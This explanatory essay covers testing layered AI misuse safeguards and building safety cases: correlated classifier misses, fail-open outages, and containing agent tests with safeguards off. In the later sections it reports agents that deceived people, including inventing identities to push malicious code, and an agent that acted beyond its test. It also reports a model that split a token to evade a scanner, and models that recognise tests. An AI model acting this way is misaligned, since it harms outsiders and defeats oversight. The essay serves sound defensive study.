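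The version with no safeguards is the baseline. If the bare model gives a harmful reply to only 700 of the 1,000 requests, the other 300 do not test the safeguards, just as an inactive fault does not test a system's fault tolerance. Fourteen harmful replies with all layers on would then be a failure rate of 2% (14 of 700) instead of 1.4% (14 of 1,000).

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides real figures for all eight combinations. The study's safeguards approve or block an agent's actions before they happen, so they differ from misuse safeguards, but the same logic applies. Three Claude models (Haiku, Opus and Sonnet) each judged 560 actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a company's live database. The table shows how many of these actions got past all the active judges. Referring an action to a human reviewer counts as stopping it.

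| Active judges | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| None | 560 |
| Haiku | 59 |
| Opus | 59 |
| Sonnet | 95 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 |
| All three | 26 |

Removing Sonnet from the full set raises the misses only from 26 to 29, because the other two judges catch almost everything that Sonnet catches. Sonnet is mainly a backup. It stops 465 of the 560 actions by itself, so if both other judges failed, there would be 95 misses instead of 560. A tester who only removed Sonnet from the full set would not see this and might call it useless.

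In the extreme case, two layers stop exactly the same requests, so removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets all of those requests through. A developer who deleted both because removing each one alone had no effect would make a serious mistake. Removing a layer may also change nothing because the layer was never connected or the tester's switch did not work. Running the layer without the others distinguishes a redundant layer from one that does not work.

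Conversely, a layer with a mediocre score alone can add a great deal to other layers. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. By itself, it missed 75 of the 560 actions, more than Haiku or Opus did, but adding it to the three judges reduced their joint misses from 26 to 4. Yang then extended the rules to cover more cloud services, which lowered the layer's own miss rate by a fifth on a stricter count. The extension stopped nothing that the judges would have missed, so the combined system was no safer on these actions.

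Yang could calculate the results for all eight combinations from one set of recorded verdicts, because every judge read the same text and none of them changed it. This shortcut fails for the chatbot, because its output classifier reads what the model writes, which is mostly refusals when refusal training is on. Harmful replies then rarely reach the classifier, so a low number of misses is no evidence that it works. To test it properly, the tester needs the version of the model without refusal training.

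She should also send harmless requests to every version. Any single layer can block a request, so each added layer can stop more dangerous requests but can also refuse more harmless ones, making the product less useful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used separate tests of seven safeguards to predict that all seven together would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the full set actually refused 83%.

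### When two layers miss the same requests

Suppose the tester sends 1,000 disallowed requests to two layers, A and B, and each layer misses 100. If the misses were independent, layer B would miss 10% of the 100 requests that layer A misses, so both layers would miss the same 10 requests. The tester checks the records and finds 60 requests that both layers missed.

| | B stops the request | B misses the request |
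|---|---|---|
| A stops the request | 860 | 40 |
| A misses the request | 40 | 60 |

Layer B misses 10% of all requests, but 60% of the 100 that layer A misses (95% interval about 50% to 69%). Defence in depth depends on the second figure, because B makes a difference only when A has failed. Among the 900 requests that A stops, B misses 4.4%.

B is still useful despite the overlap, because switching it off would raise the number of harmful replies from 60 to 100. But a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would have predicted only 10 harmful replies with both safeguards on, instead of the actual 60.

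The same result can be written as a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the formula

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' own miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Setting ρ to 0 gives the simple product. In the example, 0.06 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so ρ is about 0.56.

Yang's judges show a similar overlap. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 actions. If their misses were independent, they would share about 6, but they shared 29. All three judges would share one, but they shared 26. A judge from another developer, whose results were collected with the same care, brought no clear advantage. The rule layer, by contrast, shared 9 misses with Haiku and 7 with Opus, close to the 8 or so expected in each case if the misses were independent.

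Yang does not conclude that rules and language models fail independently, because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate connection and the planned statistical test for independence did not pass. Independence is also of limited use when a layer is weak. The rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services and similar systems, for which nobody had written the basic rules. None of the tests included an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, which is the normal situation in misuse.

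Part of the overlap probably arises because some requests are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. The rest may come from something the judges have in common, or from difficulty that the measurement did not capture.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that it can cancel the benefit of having spare components, and credit the nuclear industry with much of the early work on it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives an example from the Sequoyah power plant in 1998. Some of the plant's feedwater pumps had electric motors and others had steam turbines, so a power cut should not have stopped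 them all. But both kinds used the same sort of packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, and the packing failed in both.

The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure probability *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a shared part, β*Q*. When the shared cause strikes, every component in the group fails. For two layers, this gives approximately

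joint miss rate = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

In the example with 60 joint misses, *Q* is 0.1 and the joint miss rate is 0.06, so β is about 0.58. Under the model, about 58 of the 60 joint misses have a shared cause and the other two are coincidences.

If the developer halves the independent misses of both layers, each layer's miss rate falls from 10% to about 8%, but the joint misses only fall from 60 to about 59. Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps either, because the 58 shared misses remain. To get far below 58, she has to find and fix the shared cause or add a layer that does not have it.

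Yang's data allow a rough check of this prediction. With β set to 0.46 to fit the joint misses of Haiku and Opus, the model predicts that about 27 misses would remain after adding a third judge of the same kind. When Sonnet was added, 26 remained. The close match is partly luck, because the model assumes equally reliable components and Sonnet missed far more actions than the other two. The model also ignores causes of failure that affect only some of the components. The NRC uses a more detailed method in its risk models, estimating separately how often two, three or more components fail together, but this method needs records of many past failures, which few developers of AI safeguards are likely to have.

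A value for β does not identify the cause. For that, the NRC's handbook lists factors that couple components, such as the same design, environment or maintenance. The equivalents for misuse safeguards suggest tests of their own:

| What the layers share | Example | Fault to inject |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The classifier is another copy of the model it protects | Swap in a classifier that uses a different model, and compare the joint misses |
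| A policy text | Both classifiers work from one list of forbidden topics | Delete a topic from a test copy of the list |
| A service | Both classifiers run on the same servers | Stop the servers |
| An identity check | Access limits and monitoring both trust the same user record | Mark a test account as a verified user by mistake |

The case in the first row is plausible, since the Frontier Model Forum mentions using another instance of the same model as an ordinary way to build a classifier. Switching off one layer at a time would not directly reveal any of these weaknesses, because the part that the remaining layers share keeps working, so the tester has to break that shared part.

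Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards used together can let through more attacks than would be expected from testing each layer separately, so a β measured on a fixed list of requests is only a starting point.

### When a safeguard stops responding

In the tests described so far, the tester deliberately removes layers for a whole run. In service, a classifier is more likely to become unavailable for ten minutes because a server is overloaded. Engineers say that the product fails closed if it blocks the unchecked requests and fails open if it lets them through.

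A product that fails closed is unavailable to every user whenever the classifier is down, even though almost all users are harmless. A product that fails open loses a layer of protection without any visible sign. A compromise would be to block only the dangerous topics, but the product normally relies on the classifier to recognise those, so it would need another signal that still works, such as a short list of fixed rules or the user's access level.

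The average miss rate is a poor guide to this choice. Suppose the two layers in the earlier example together let through 60 of 1,000 disallowed requests, and 100 get through when layer B is down. If B is down 1% of the time and the product fails open, the average rises only from 60 to 60.4. But a malicious user who notices the outage can send all her requests while it lasts, when the miss rate is 100 in 1,000.

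The tester should try several kinds of outage, because the software may treat them differently. The classifier can return an error, return an empty verdict, respond too late, or not respond at all. If the surrounding program blocks a request only when the verdict contains the word "dangerous", it will treat an empty verdict as approval. This silent fault in the safeguard can persist for weeks. If an output classifier checks a reply while the model is writing it, the tester should also make the classifier fail halfway through, when the user may already have half of the answer.

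Application developers share some of this responsibility. Microsoft advises customers who use its content filter to check that the filter's result contains no error object. This suggests that an application can receive a result even when the filter did not finish properly, and that an application that doesn't look for the error would treat the result as normal. A tester can inject such an error object and see what the application does.

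Every outage test needs a second pass condition, which is that someone who can repair the classifier receives an alert within a set time, say five minutes. The tester has to check that the alert arrives, because it may depend on the same servers as the classifier. Some services also monitor for signs of misuse in addition to filtering content, as Microsoft does with Azure OpenAI. Users notice nothing when such monitoring stops for a day, so the test should also establish whether the restored system goes back over the requests it missed.

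Human reviewers can be absent too. One of Yang's judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops all of these, and 9.8% if there is no reviewer and they go ahead. A tester can leave the review queue unattended to see whether the product blocks referred actions or lets them through, and so which rate applies.

A safeguard can also change while it keeps running. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to one Claude model, the service answered with an older version. In 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each call revealed the change. The injector's log should therefore include the versions of every safeguard and the main model.

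Tests that switch off a misuse safeguard belong on a separate copy of the product, with test accounts. Netflix tests its fallbacks on a small share of real customers, but switching off a misuse safeguard for 1% of the public would be reckless.

### Testing the safeguards and testing the model

AISI recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering, and what they assume. They should then list the safeguards, collect evidence that these work, plan regular retests, and judge whether all of this is sufficient. The evidence can come from attacks on the complete set of safeguards or on single components, and AISI wants outside parties to gather or assess it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses such results in an example safety case.

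The Frontier Model Forum gives good reasons for testing both single components and whole systems. Component tests find specific weaknesses earlier, while whole-system tests can reveal problems between parts that each work correctly. But it describes general practice and does not prescribe removing safeguard layers one at a time. Company policies have not always been more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic's standard for deploying its more capable models required defence in depth, monitoring and red-teaming (simulated attacks), but set no measurable protocols for them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

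Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 5 come closer to a layer-removal test. In the web browsing test, Anthropic switched the two extra safeguards on or off together, so a reader cannot tell whether either one would have been enough by itself. The coding test is easier to interpret because Anthropic changed only the filter.

A test with every safeguard off measures what the model could do if all the safeguards failed, and so how much depends on them. If the model can help with a dangerous task, the developer needs strong safeguards for that task; if it cannot, weak safeguards matter less. The result does not show how well the safeguards work, and readers should not quote it as the risk from the public product. OpenAI's prompt-injection results for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards switched off have the same limitation.

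To measure what a classifier contributes, the tester has to run the same tasks with it on and off. AISI ran its best-known test of 2026 only with the classifier off.

### Containing a test with the safeguards off

In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated computer network. To measure their full ability, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took outside the test, across 10 of 122 runs, directed at real people and organisations.

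In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a project maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, and it cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic, whose model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, said it was conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

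The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such actions therefore occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with Sol. These proportions are not reliable estimates of the two models' failure rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. A single early incident may account for several of the nine Mythos 5 runs.

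The runs also cannot show whether the classifiers would have prevented any of this, because AISI did not repeat the runs with the classifiers on. Developers build these classifiers mainly to stop people from misusing a model, but here nobody had asked for an attack on outsiders, and the agents were trying to complete their task.

AISI names several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went outside the test in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. Earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions, and AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit this judgement.

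The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the first alert did not come until 28 July, when general security software detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had left the route to the internet open, so the agents did not need to break out of the isolated machines on which they ran, and none tried to.

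The incident shows that testers need defence in depth too. They had deliberately removed one layer, and the remaining technical layers were too loose to replace it. The attack on the open-source project failed because a maintainer read the code carefully, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases.

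Anyone who switches off a safeguard should first put another barrier in place, outside the model, that works even if the model misbehaves. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that every task has a solution within the rules. A smaller team could limit network access to a short list of permitted addresses and store the necessary tools on a local server. If the task involves interacting with websites or people, the team can simulate them. This makes the test somewhat less realistic and may lower the agent's score, so the team should mention it when reporting the result. The team should also delete accounts, files and messages after each run so that the next agent cannot find them.

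These barriers are components too, and they can fail. Before the first agent starts, the tester can inject a harmless fault by running a program on the agent's machine that tries to reach a forbidden address. The network should block the connection, the monitor should raise an alarm, and the person on duty should be able to stop the run. If any of these steps fails, the classifiers stay on until someone has fixed the problem.

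## What the results can establish in a safety argument

A developer who has tested a product's tools, documents and safeguards still has to decide whether the product is safe enough to release. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, developers justify this decision in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is part of the argument, so a safety case for an online shop's refund agent would not cover the same agent in a bank.

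### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for tests or other evidence to support. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) insists on explicit claims, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "The refund agent is safe" is too vague to test, but the shop's tester could support this narrower claim:

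- Claim: when the refund tool has paid but the model receives a timeout, the shop pays twice in at most 1% of cases.
- Evidence: the tester injected this fault into 300 different customer requests. The injector's log confirms that it became active every time, and the payment ledger shows one refund per order.
- Argument: if the true rate were above 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a double refund would be below 5%.

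The argument also needs several assumptions:

- Real lost confirmations look the same to the model as the injected timeout.
- The 300 requests resemble those that customers will send, and the runs did not influence one another.
- The test copy of the payment system behaves like the live one.
- The tester watched the ledger long enough to see a late second payment.
- The shop releases the same model, prompt and tools that she tested.
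- The agent does not behave differently because it is in a test.

Each assumption needs its own evidence. For the second, she could draw the requests at random from last month's chats. The claim is deliberately narrow and excludes payments still in progress when the timeout occurs, which were the harder case in Li's experiments.

### From single runs to rates

One harmful run is enough to prove that a weakness exists, provided the run is valid and the injected fault could really occur. If the shop pays a refund twice in one run, the claim that it never does so is false, however many other runs ended well. The tester doesn't need a representative sample to prove this, but she does need runs without the fault to show that the fault, and not one of the agent's ordinary mistakes, caused the harm.

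Safe runs support a weaker conclusion, an upper limit on the failure rate for only the faults and conditions tested. Some doubt also always remains about whether the test was valid. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that safety claims can rarely be made with certainty, and that the safety argument should include the doubt.

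Suppose the tester is 95% sure that her assumptions hold and that the rate of double refunds is at most 1%. If the assumptions are wrong, her test sets no limit, and the rate could be as high as 100%. The probability that the next lost confirmation causes a double refund is then at most 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%. Five of those 5.95 percentage points come from doubt about the assumptions, so another 3,000 runs of the same kind would lower the total by less than one point. She would gain more by checking whether the test payment system behaves like the live one.

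No number of safe runs covers a fault that is missing from the fault model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internally used model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them at runtime. Testing the scanner with any number of intact tokens would not have revealed this failure. OpenAI's evaluations had not captured this and similar behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

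### Adding up the risk

To estimate how much harm a product will cause, the tester has to combine her results with the frequency of each fault:

expected harms = *N* × (Σ *q*<sub>f</sub>*h*<sub>f</sub> + *u*)

*N* is the number of queries, *q*<sub>f</sub> is the share of queries in which fault *f* occurs, and *h*<sub>f</sub> is the chance of harm when it does. The sum runs over the faults in the fault model. The remainder *u* is the harm per query from everything else, including unlisted faults and unlisted combinations of faults.

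Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 queries and causes harm in 2% of those cases. In 10 million queries, it occurs 10,000 times and causes 200 harms. If the fault is really ten times as common, it causes 2,000 harms.

Fault injection measures only *h*. If the 2% comes from 10 harmful outcomes in 500 independent runs, its 95% interval is about 1.1% to 3.6%, or roughly 110 to 360 harms. A tenfold error in the fault frequency would matter much more, and more injections would not correct it. The tester has to get the frequency from the live product's logs and, for silent faults, from regular checks of a random sample of tool replies and documents.

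The sum should include *u* even though there is no test for it, because incidents in the live product give at least a rough idea of its size. If the shop investigates 40 harmful incidents and traces 10 of them to causes outside its fault model, the sum missed about a quarter of the harm that the shop noticed. The sum also treats all harms as equal, so a developer should add up minor losses and serious injuries separately.

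### Very low failure rates

Injection can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed because it creates rare faults on demand. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes harm in at most 1 of 100,000 ordinary queries, a tester would need about 300,000 queries without harm. If lost confirmations occur in 1 of 1,000 queries, 300 injections without harm show with the same confidence that at most about 1% of lost confirmations lead to harm, so this fault causes harm in at most about 1 of 100,000 queries. This thousandfold reduction depends on the accuracy of the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the result covers only this fault.

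Some systems need far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers software that may fail only once in ten million to a billion hours. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years. If the software failed and its developers repaired it, they would have to justify counting the hours run before the repair.

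Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot avoid this problem by building two separate versions and multiplying their failure rates. That calculation requires the versions to fail independently, which experiments cannot establish at such low rates either. The evidence would have to come from joint failures, which are as rare as the failures that made direct testing impossible. The assumption of independence is often false, and the overlap between misuse safeguards is one example.

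Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion. A Bayesian calculation helps explain why. Suppose an observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible and then watches a program run for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and she can be 99% confident about only the next ten. To be that confident about a much longer period, she needs strong reasons from outside the test.

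According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

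These limits also matter for products far less critical than aircraft. If a medical assistant answers 10 million queries a year and its developer accepts one serious harm in that time, the developer would need about 30 million harmless runs to support that rate. A safety case that depends less on the model is usually better. In the shop, the payment system could reject any second refund on an order unless a member of staff approves it. Engineers can inspect and test this rule as ordinary software, and it holds whatever the model does.

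### Objections and replies

Unrealistic faults are a serious objection to a measured rate but a weaker one to a harmful run. In the MCP-Injector study, most faulty runs left the agent with no working tools, so its scores are weak evidence of how the agent would handle ordinary failures. A harmful run caused by an artificial fault still exposes a real weakness if something similar could happen in service. The tester can check realism by mixing injected tool replies with real failures from the logs and asking an engineer to tell them apart.

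**Nobody tested the combinations.** This problem is easy to miss in the risk sum because two rare faults seem unlikely to coincide. Suppose two faults each affect 1 in 1,000 queries and cause harm half the time when they coincide. If they are independent, they coincide in about 10 of 10 million queries and cause about five harms. But if one server failure can cause both, and the second fault occurs in half of the queries that have the first, they coincide in 5,000 queries and cause about 2,500 harms. The shop cannot test every pair of faults, but it can list the pairs that share a server, a data source or a supplier and test those first.

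Attackers adapt, so neither *q* nor *h* is fixed, and an average over known attacks can't support a claim about future ones. A developer can instead measure how long skilled attackers take to get past the safeguards, and argue that this effort would deter or delay the people she is worried about.

A test result applies only to the version of the system that the tester examined. The safety case should list the changes that would invalidate the result, such as a new model, prompt, tool, classifier or document store, and the developer should rerun the affected tests after each one. The developer can do this only after noticing the change, which is another reason to log model versions.

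**The model may recognise the test.** OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that models are getting better at spotting inconsistencies in tool responses and synthetic data. Injected faults are especially easy to spot, because a false tool reply often contradicts something else in the model's input. OpenAI also describes a comparison in which models respected warnings more often in production than in evaluations. The evaluations therefore made the models look worse on this point, so a tester cannot assume that her results are too favourable.

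A good agent should notice when a tool reply makes no sense, so noticing an injected fault doesn't by itself make the result misleading. The result is misleading only if the agent concludes that it is in a test and behaves differently than it would with a real customer. The tester can run the same fault twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User 1", and once in a copy of a real conversation. If the agent behaves differently in the two runs, its results depend on those signs. If it behaves the same, the objection that it recognised the test is weaker but not refuted, because it may have recognised both versions. The tester should also look for natural cases of the same fault in the live logs and compare the agent's responses.

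### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning parts and recommends fault injection for testing safety mechanisms, most strongly for functions at ASIL D, the highest of its four integrity levels. For random hardware faults, it also sets coverage targets, which reach 99% at that level. Engineers can weight these faults by the known failure rates of electronic parts, but there are no comparable tables for language model errors such as misreading a returns policy.

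UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It calls for a safety case but gives developers considerable freedom in how to support it. Injection results can serve as evidence, but developers have to explain why the injected faults were realistic and why they consider the list of faults long enough.

A perception network can miss a cyclist without malfunctioning, so a standard about malfunctions does not fully cover it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024, the current edition), addresses this gap for series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It covers systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, and also "output insufficiencies", which include wrong outputs from a network in which nothing has broken. One clause explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems, and another deals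 with fault models, the chain from cause to effect, and the classification of errors by their effect on safety. That classification is a useful basis for choosing what to inject.

For example, a tester can distort the sensor readings fed to a network that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery, then check whether the network's error stays within the limit that the safety case assumes. Without that limit, the tester can measure the error but not decide whether it is acceptable. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) likewise begins with the safety requirements that the AI system has to meet.

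### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is low. In an inability safety case, the developer shows that the model cannot provide dangerous help. If the model can, the developer needs a control safety case, which shows that the safeguards prevent misuse. Testing the model with all safeguards off supports the first argument, and attacking the safeguards supports the second.

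Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out the second argument for a hypothetical developer. The top claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the expected harm above a threshold *T*. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add substantial risk in only one way, by helping novices along one known path to harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
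- While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, the risk along that path stays below *T*.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from a red team, people paid for getting past the safeguards. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. The developer then records how long each red team member takes to get useful answers to them.

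Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. The system notifies an attacker when it would have banned her and adds time to her score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. This division is sensible because the test still reflects an important dependence of bans on the classifiers. An attack that fools the classifiers also avoids the ban, so the system adds no time to the attacker's score.

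To turn this effort into risk, Clymer and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success depends on how long people keep trying. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, half lasting 30 days and half 60. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 2% after 30 days and 5% after 60, so the average is 3.5% and the expected number of successes is 0.7 a year.

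Now suppose the safeguards double the time that each stage takes. People who try for 60 days get only as far as they would have got in 30, which gives them a 2% chance. The others get as far as they would have in 15 days, which gives them, say, no chance. The average falls to 1%, or 0.2 successes a year. If there would be 0.1 successes without any assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.1. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the success curve of the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because the added risk could then never be positive.)

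Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden failure of all the safeguards, which amounts to injecting a fault into the risk model. In the simulation, someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets an answer to any request. With the example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months later. The developer has promised to respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access, so the argument still holds. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. A method that spreads on social media could easily attract more people, which would leave the developer less time to respond.

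Another assumption concerns how often the developer updates the safeguards to block newly discovered attacks. In service, updates come every 24 hours, but in the test they come after 24 hours or after every three successful requests, whichever is sooner. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong, the test makes the safeguards look better than they are, since a real attacker could collect 20 answers before the next update.

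Expert judgement is the only evidence listed for several other claims, including that the requests are representative and that the risk model is cautious. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple and its numbers are highly uncertain. They also leave open how to handle harm that needs only a few requests or happens within days. In May 2025 they argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety tests. A developer writing a safety case for a current model would need to check this argument again before reusing it.

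The example's main strength is that a reader can see which assumption to challenge. She can double the assumed number of attempts after a jailbreak, recalculate the risk and check whether a month is still fast enough. She could not do this if she were told only that red-teamers needed 40 hours to break the safeguards.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A model can also cause harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those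 for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. They should use versions of the model from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. They should also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and install monitoring that alerts a person on duty and automatically pauses a dangerous run.

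Fault injection could test several safety measures. An engineer could trigger a harmless forbidden action and measure how long the system takes to pause the run, then repeat the test with the monitor offline or the alert undelivered. She could also try to change a stored record. If the run continues whenever the monitor is offline, the automatic pause cannot be used in the safety case as protection during an outage.

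The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal is far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that it relies on listing risks, which is the problem of the remainder *u* in the risk sum. He also wants developers to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Fault injection gives a good reason to agree, because an error that one layer masks may cause harm when that layer fails.

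In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was keeping its frontier training runs off the live internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. An escape proves that the containment has a gap, but a failed attempt is useful evidence only if the models were capable of finding such gaps and really tried. OpenAI could check this by occasionally opening a gap on purpose, inside a second barrier, and seeing whether the models find it.
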